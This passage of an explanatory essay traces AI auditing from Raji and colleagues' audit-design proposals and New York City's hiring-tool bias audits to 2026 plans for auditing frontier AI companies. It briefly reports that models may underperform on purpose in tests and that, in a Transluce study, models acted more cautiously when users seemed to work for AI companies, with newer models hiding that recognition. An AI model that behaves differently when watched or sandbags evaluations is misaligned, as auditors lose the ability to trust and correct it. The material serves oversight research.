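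This is a reasonable answer to the fear of leaks, but the NIST example supports only part of the argument because a testing interface gives auditors only black-box access. To check how a company collected its training data, or which risks its engineers discussed, an auditor would need the kind of records that financial auditors see. An intermediary could also arrange access to those records, but it would need stronger legal powers and would expose more of the company's secrets.

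### Training, standards and accreditation

Auditors also need to agree with one another. In one study, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Raji and colleagues recommend training, common standards and accreditation for AI auditors, but warn that very detailed standards can encourage people to follow a checklist instead of using their judgement.

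Raji and colleagues are less sure about government licences. Studies of accountants and dentists found that stricter licensing did not improve quality, while studies of teachers had mixed results. Licensing can also reduce the number of people available to do the work, which would be a serious drawback in a new field. They think accreditation by a professional body is preferable, and want it open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. The evidence for accreditation is thinner than their confidence suggests. Their survey shows that it is universal where auditees choose and pay their auditors, but not that it works.

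### After the audit

Publishing results can put pressure on companies, but not reliably. A study in Berlin found that food businesses followed the rules better when they knew inspection results would be public, while other studies found no such effect. An analysis of restaurant grades in ten American jurisdictions found inflated and inconsistent grades, and the grading scheme took inspectors away from more serious hazards.

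Raji and colleagues therefore propose, as a compromise, a register of all audits that would show at least a summary of each to the public or to vetted people. Regulators might see more. The accounting oversight board similarly keeps some criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. A register would stop companies from hiding bad audits, though a summary may leave out details that another researcher needs to find a mistake.

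Examples from AI auditing directly support repeating an audit after the first result. One is the second round of Gender Shades tests. In another, repeated audits showed that Facebook was still delivering job and housing ads in discriminatory ways after it had said it would stop.

Raji and colleagues call their evidence selective and incomplete. They suggest that the five choices may depend on each other; access, for instance, may only help if the auditor is independent. They do not say whether lawmakers, regulators or the industry should carry out the reforms.

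### What auditors said they needed

For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people and 189 organisations connected with AI audits. They received 152 survey responses and interviewed leading practitioners. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and the auditors among them often said they lacked power. Of the 43 who answered a question on unmet needs, 65% could not get auditees to commit to fixing problems by a deadline. Eighty percent of auditors had recommended changes that the auditee did not make.

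Access differed as *Outsider Oversight* would predict. None of the first-party auditors reported lacking necessary data or technical access, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors. Each group had only 11 to 16 members, so the percentages are rough.

Respondents were less keen on parts of Raji's plan. Incident reporting ranked third among 13 regulatory priorities, but accreditation came near the bottom, and 73% preferred several specialised agencies to a single body regulating AI audits. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still suggest considering accreditation, but warn that it could become a rubber stamp or exclude journalists and community groups. Although 95% supported compulsory audits, many respondents study or sell audits, so the figure is poor evidence that compulsory audits would work.

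The survey also found that 82% of respondents wanted mandatory disclosure of audit results, but only four of 43 auditors supplied a link to any. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients.

Raji co-wrote two papers in 2024 on audit tools and what audits achieve. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and reviewed several hundred audit tools. Many of the tools helped people evaluate a system, but there was less help for discovering harms beforehand or pressing for change afterwards. In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues compared audits by groups including regulators, journalists, academics and consultancies, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. They linked an audit's success to its design and institutional setting as well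 as its method.

### New York City makes audits compulsory

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* put a weaker version of these ideas into practice. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have needed an independent bias audit every year. The main statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

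If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

The law departs from *Outsider Oversight* on most of the five choices:

| Design choice | Raji and colleagues' recommendation | New York City's law |
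|---|---|---|
| Target and scope | Incident reports help select targets; audits ask precise questions | Employers judge whether the law covers their tool; audits cover sex, race and ethnicity |
| Independence | A regulator or accreditation body chooses the auditor, or a central fund pays | The employer hires an auditor with no financial stake in the company |
| Access | Vetted auditors get access through an intermediary | The employer's auditor usually cannot inspect the vendor's system or training data |
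| Standards | Training, common standards and accreditation | Rules for calculating the ratios, but no accreditation |
| After the audit | A central register of summaries | A summary on the employer's own website |

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for employers' audit results in autumn 2023. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13.

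Wright and colleagues call this result "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report means a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

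The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer may have good reason not to publish, because the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, whereas a poor ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

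In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every public audit they could find up to November 2024. Finding and processing the 116 audits, which appeared in 44 reports, took hundreds of hours. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend central repositories for audits, much like the register that Raji and colleagues proposed.

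They also found that missing demographic data could hide violations of the four-fifths rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and none advanced. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be about 0.64.

Enforcement depended largely on complaints, which is risky when applicants cannot tell whether the law covers the software that assessed them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in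 the same audits. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

New York City's experience supports the warning in *Outsider Oversight* that requiring audits is not enough. It is much weaker evidence for the paper's proposed remedies, because the city has not tried an oversight board, independently chosen auditors or a central register. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees, which is a broader question than a bias audit's ratios can answer.

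## Audits of frontier AI companies, and what they took from this work (2023 to December 2026)

A bias audit in New York counts how often a hiring tool selects people from each group. People use a frontier AI company's models for almost anything, so an audit of the company has no single decision to count. The auditor might instead ask whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether thieves could copy the model, and whether the company follows its own safety policy.

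*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such audits. Its 48 authors work at universities, think tanks and organisations that test AI models, some of which could earn money from the audits the paper recommends. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, behaviour that the developers did not intend, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on an AI system. For each kind, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and the industry's best practice. Raji and colleagues had also defined an audit as a comparison with stated expectations, but most of their AI examples were single products, while Brundage and colleagues want to audit the whole company.

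One reason is that the riskiest model may not be on sale. Buolamwini and Gebru could test face analysis products because any paying developer could use them. A frontier company may keep a dangerous model for its own staff, or give a few customers a version with fewer safeguards. An outsider who tests the public version would learn little about either. Judging the company by that version risks what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion about the whole drawn from examining one part. They also warn that models may come to perform badly on purpose in tests, a problem that auditors of face classifiers did not have.

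### How much an auditor needs to see

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues treated lack of access as the greatest weakness of AI auditing. With frontier models, researchers began to argue about which kinds of access matter. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for two kinds beyond black-box access. White-box access covers the inside of the model, including its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, such as its training data, documents and the company's own test results. An auditor with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) and see whether its safeguards survive. Black-box tests might show that the model refuses every dangerous request, but not how easily someone with a stolen copy could remove the refusals.

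Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access lets auditors see how the actual system behaves, works with any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They leave open the question of when auditors need deeper access, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it appears.

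At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models still had only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the company could influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, indicating how far to trust an audit. At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and largely rely on what the company tells them about everything else. They might report no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but they would miss abilities that take skill to draw out. At level 2, auditors work for months, rerun the company's own tests and check that it followed its rules for releasing a model. They could catch a company that reports only its best results, but probably not one that hides a whole training run.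 At level 3, auditors also get continuous access to all major training and deployment, and someone other than the auditee must pay for the audit. At level 4, auditors should catch even a company that is determined to deceive them, through unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records from its hardware.

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they did not think anyone could yet carry out the top two levels, though they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon. *Saving Face* raised the problem that people read too much into a good audit result. The levels could help with this because anyone who reads a level 1 report could look up what such an audit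 cannot detect.

### The White House Accord and Amodei's proposals

Outside audits became a political subject in the second half of 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies to confirm whether a slowdown was real. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier companies and let the government block risky training.

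Between the two essays, on 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of checks. A company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

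Deadlines followed on 3 December. The companies agreed to set up their own safety teams and engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for the board committee to meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

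Under these dates, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would check. Because the standards are also internal, a company with lax ones could satisfy its auditor. SMACTR had the same weakness, though the signatories here have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The table compares these proposals on the design features from *Outsider Oversight*, with separate rows for publication and the response to a bad result. "Not reported" means that accounts of the proposal don't specify that detail.

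| Design feature | White House Accord (September 2026) | Amodei's proposals (September and November 2026) | Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and scope | Controls on frontier models, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to computer systems | Risk assessments and tests of frontier models; whether a slowdown is real | The whole company and four kinds of risk |
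| Who picks and pays the auditor | The company hires the auditor; other funding not reported | Not reported | Standard contracts to limit shopping for a lenient auditor; payment from another source at levels 3 and 4 |
| What the auditor may see | Not reported | At Anthropic, about as much as the company's own risk teams | More at each level, from a system and its documents up to all major training runs |
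| Who accredits the auditor | Not reported | Not reported | A new accreditation programme and a non-profit oversight body |
| What is published | Reports go to a board committee; public release not reported | Evaluators may publish; Anthropic may redact some kinds of information | A public summary; the full report goes to the board and sometimes to regulators |
| What follows a bad result | The board committee sees that the company fixes it; no legal penalty | The government could block risky training | The auditor recommends fixes; customers, insurers and government buyers add pressure |

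The Accord is weakest on independence. The company hires the "external auditor", so the auditor would not be external under the definitions in *Outsider Oversight*. Factory audits in Gujarat used to work in a similar way, except that Gujarat's regulator certified the audit teams. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, but overseeing AI safety is different from accrediting and disciplining auditors.

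Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to auditees paying their auditors, and called for progress by the end of 2026, before habits set in. The six companies agreed to hire their own auditors by the same deadline. Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees, but there are currently so few frontier companies that a specialist auditor may struggle to stay below that.

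Congress also has a proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which would embed outside evaluators in frontier companies. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the bill comes from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, and that OpenAI supports it. The article describes two questions as unresolved in late November, who would license the auditors and who would pay them.

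### What the proposals owe to Raji's papers

The Brundage plan and *Outsider Oversight* would both create a body like the US accounting oversight board, accredit auditors and give them confidential information under safeguards. These similarities are weak evidence that *Outsider Oversight* influenced the plan, because Brundage and colleagues also studied financial auditing directly, which would have led them to the accounting board anyway.

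Their citations are better evidence. In a footnote, Brundage and colleagues say their vision builds on earlier work, including field scans of the auditing ecosystem, designs for third-party audits based on other industries, and frameworks for internal audits. These descriptions fit *Who Audits the Auditors?*, *Outsider Oversight* and the SMACTR paper, but the footnote gives no names or titles, so it is weaker evidence than a named citation. They also cite the field scan for a set of safeguards against conflicts of interest, including public registers of auditors' interests, limits on selling other services to the companies they audit, and a waiting period for people who move between an auditor and a company.

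The reference list does name Raji as a co-author of two other works. Brundage and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which has many authors, for the general claim that frontier AI is transforming society. They cite the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI safety, on models whose weights anyone can download. The proceedings were published in 2025. Both are passing citations, and neither concerns audit design.

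Casper and colleagues make the same complaint about access as *Outsider Oversight*, but they base their argument on what auditors can do with a model's weights rather than on how other industries run audits. The overlap does not show that they took the idea from Raji. The Accord's layers closely resemble the checks on a large company's accounts, which also involve internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a board committee. The layers are therefore more likely to be modeled on finance than on any paper about AI.

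The clearest citations of Raji's work for specific ideas are in *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026), a general essay on AI audits rather than a proposal for frontier companies. It cites the SMACTR paper for the view that internal and external audits complement each other, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* and a 2022 article by Raji and Buolamwini for the point that an audit produces information but does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. These citations show that people who write about AI audits still use Raji's papers, but not that the papers shaped the plans for frontier companies.

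### Raji's own views on frontier AI

Raji has been sceptical of treating AI safety mainly as a question about future models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, by Raji and Roel Dobbe, dates from a 2020 workshop and appeared online in late 2023. It responds to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential paper whose first author was Amodei, then a researcher at Google. The 2016 paper treated accidents, in which a system does something its designers did not intend, largely as technical problems. Raji and Dobbe examined real incidents and found that the 2016 paper's vocabulary covered some of what went wrong, but argued that a fuller account must also include the people and institutions around a system.

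In September 2023 Raji took part in a US Senate forum on AI with the heads of several leading technology companies. The next month, in an essay for *The Atlantic* titled *AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future*, Raji argued that lawmakers should focus on the harm AI systems were already doing instead of on hypothetical dangers.

*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), which Raji wrote with Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind and others, bears more directly on frontier audits. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks often fail to measure what matters in real use, and that case-by-case audits rarely scale. They draw three lessons from aerospace, transport and medicine: measures should reflect real-world performance, researchers should keep refining them, and the field needs lasting institutions for evaluation. The point about scale also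 applies to Raji's early audits, since a small team produced each one by hand and covered only a few products.

Civil rights advocates have made a similar complaint about the 2026 proposals. In September, Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, co-wrote a paper reviewing plans for outside assessment. According to Broadband Breakfast, the paper warns that the industry's plans mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. For example, an auditor under the Accord could test whether a model helps with chemical weapons without testing whether it treats job applicants fairly.

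### Can auditors keep pace?

In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field still had no standard for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Few organisations could assemble such a team.

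The models also complicate the tests, because their behaviour can depend on who seems to be using them. In August, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, which would make the behaviour harder for an auditor to spot.

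Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it does not detect that it is being checked. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use do not help auditors anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. Samples can reveal that a model behaves better when tested, but they will not include a danger that has not yet occurred.

Brundage and colleagues respond to the problem of speed by proposing more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year, carry out a new review after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour continuously. A conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed. They also suggest training academics as auditors to ease the shortage of experts. Most of this is still a plan, and nobody has settled how large a change in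 a model should trigger a new audit.

### Do secrecy and security justify narrow access?

Frontier AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than makers of hiring software do. Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, and a detailed test of its knowledge of biological weapons could itself help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and that companies divide the most sensitive material among several auditors. Some software lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but researchers have so far tried it only on small systems not in commercial use. The security risk is a good reason to control how auditors see sensitive material, but a weaker one to deny them access, since companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers.

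Amodei's September plan would give evaluators at Anthropic wide access and the right to publish. The company could still redact information that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, though Amodei ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Krywko quotes Chiodo as saying that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, replied that even with Amodei's limit, redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An outside body that settled disputes over redactions would answer much of Edwards's objection, and Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for that purpose.

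Chiodo also thinks auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he worries that auditors who have a desk in the building and go to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Brundage and colleagues note that the United States already embeds inspectors in its most important financial institutions and in nuclear power plants. Those inspectors work for public regulators, so the comparison is a stronger argument for embedding evaluators who answer to someone other than the company.

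### Does outside testing change what companies do?

Brundage and colleagues cite tests of unreleased models by government institutes in Britain and the United States. The tests found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Raji and colleagues had claimed that internal audits could also find problems before release, whereas the Gender Shades audits could prompt repairs only after the products were on sale.

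Bogen said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", citing the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. The survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?* found that most of the auditors surveyed had seen recommendations go unheeded, which supports her view. Brundage and colleagues largely agree, writing that audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply. They propose using insurance and government purchasing to provide some of those incentives.

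The repairs before release show that companies will fix particular faults when a tester finds them in time. They are much weaker evidence that a company would delay or abandon a valuable model because of an audit. The Accord, like SMACTR, lets the company decide how to respond to a bad result, whereas under Amodei's November legislation the government could stop the training.
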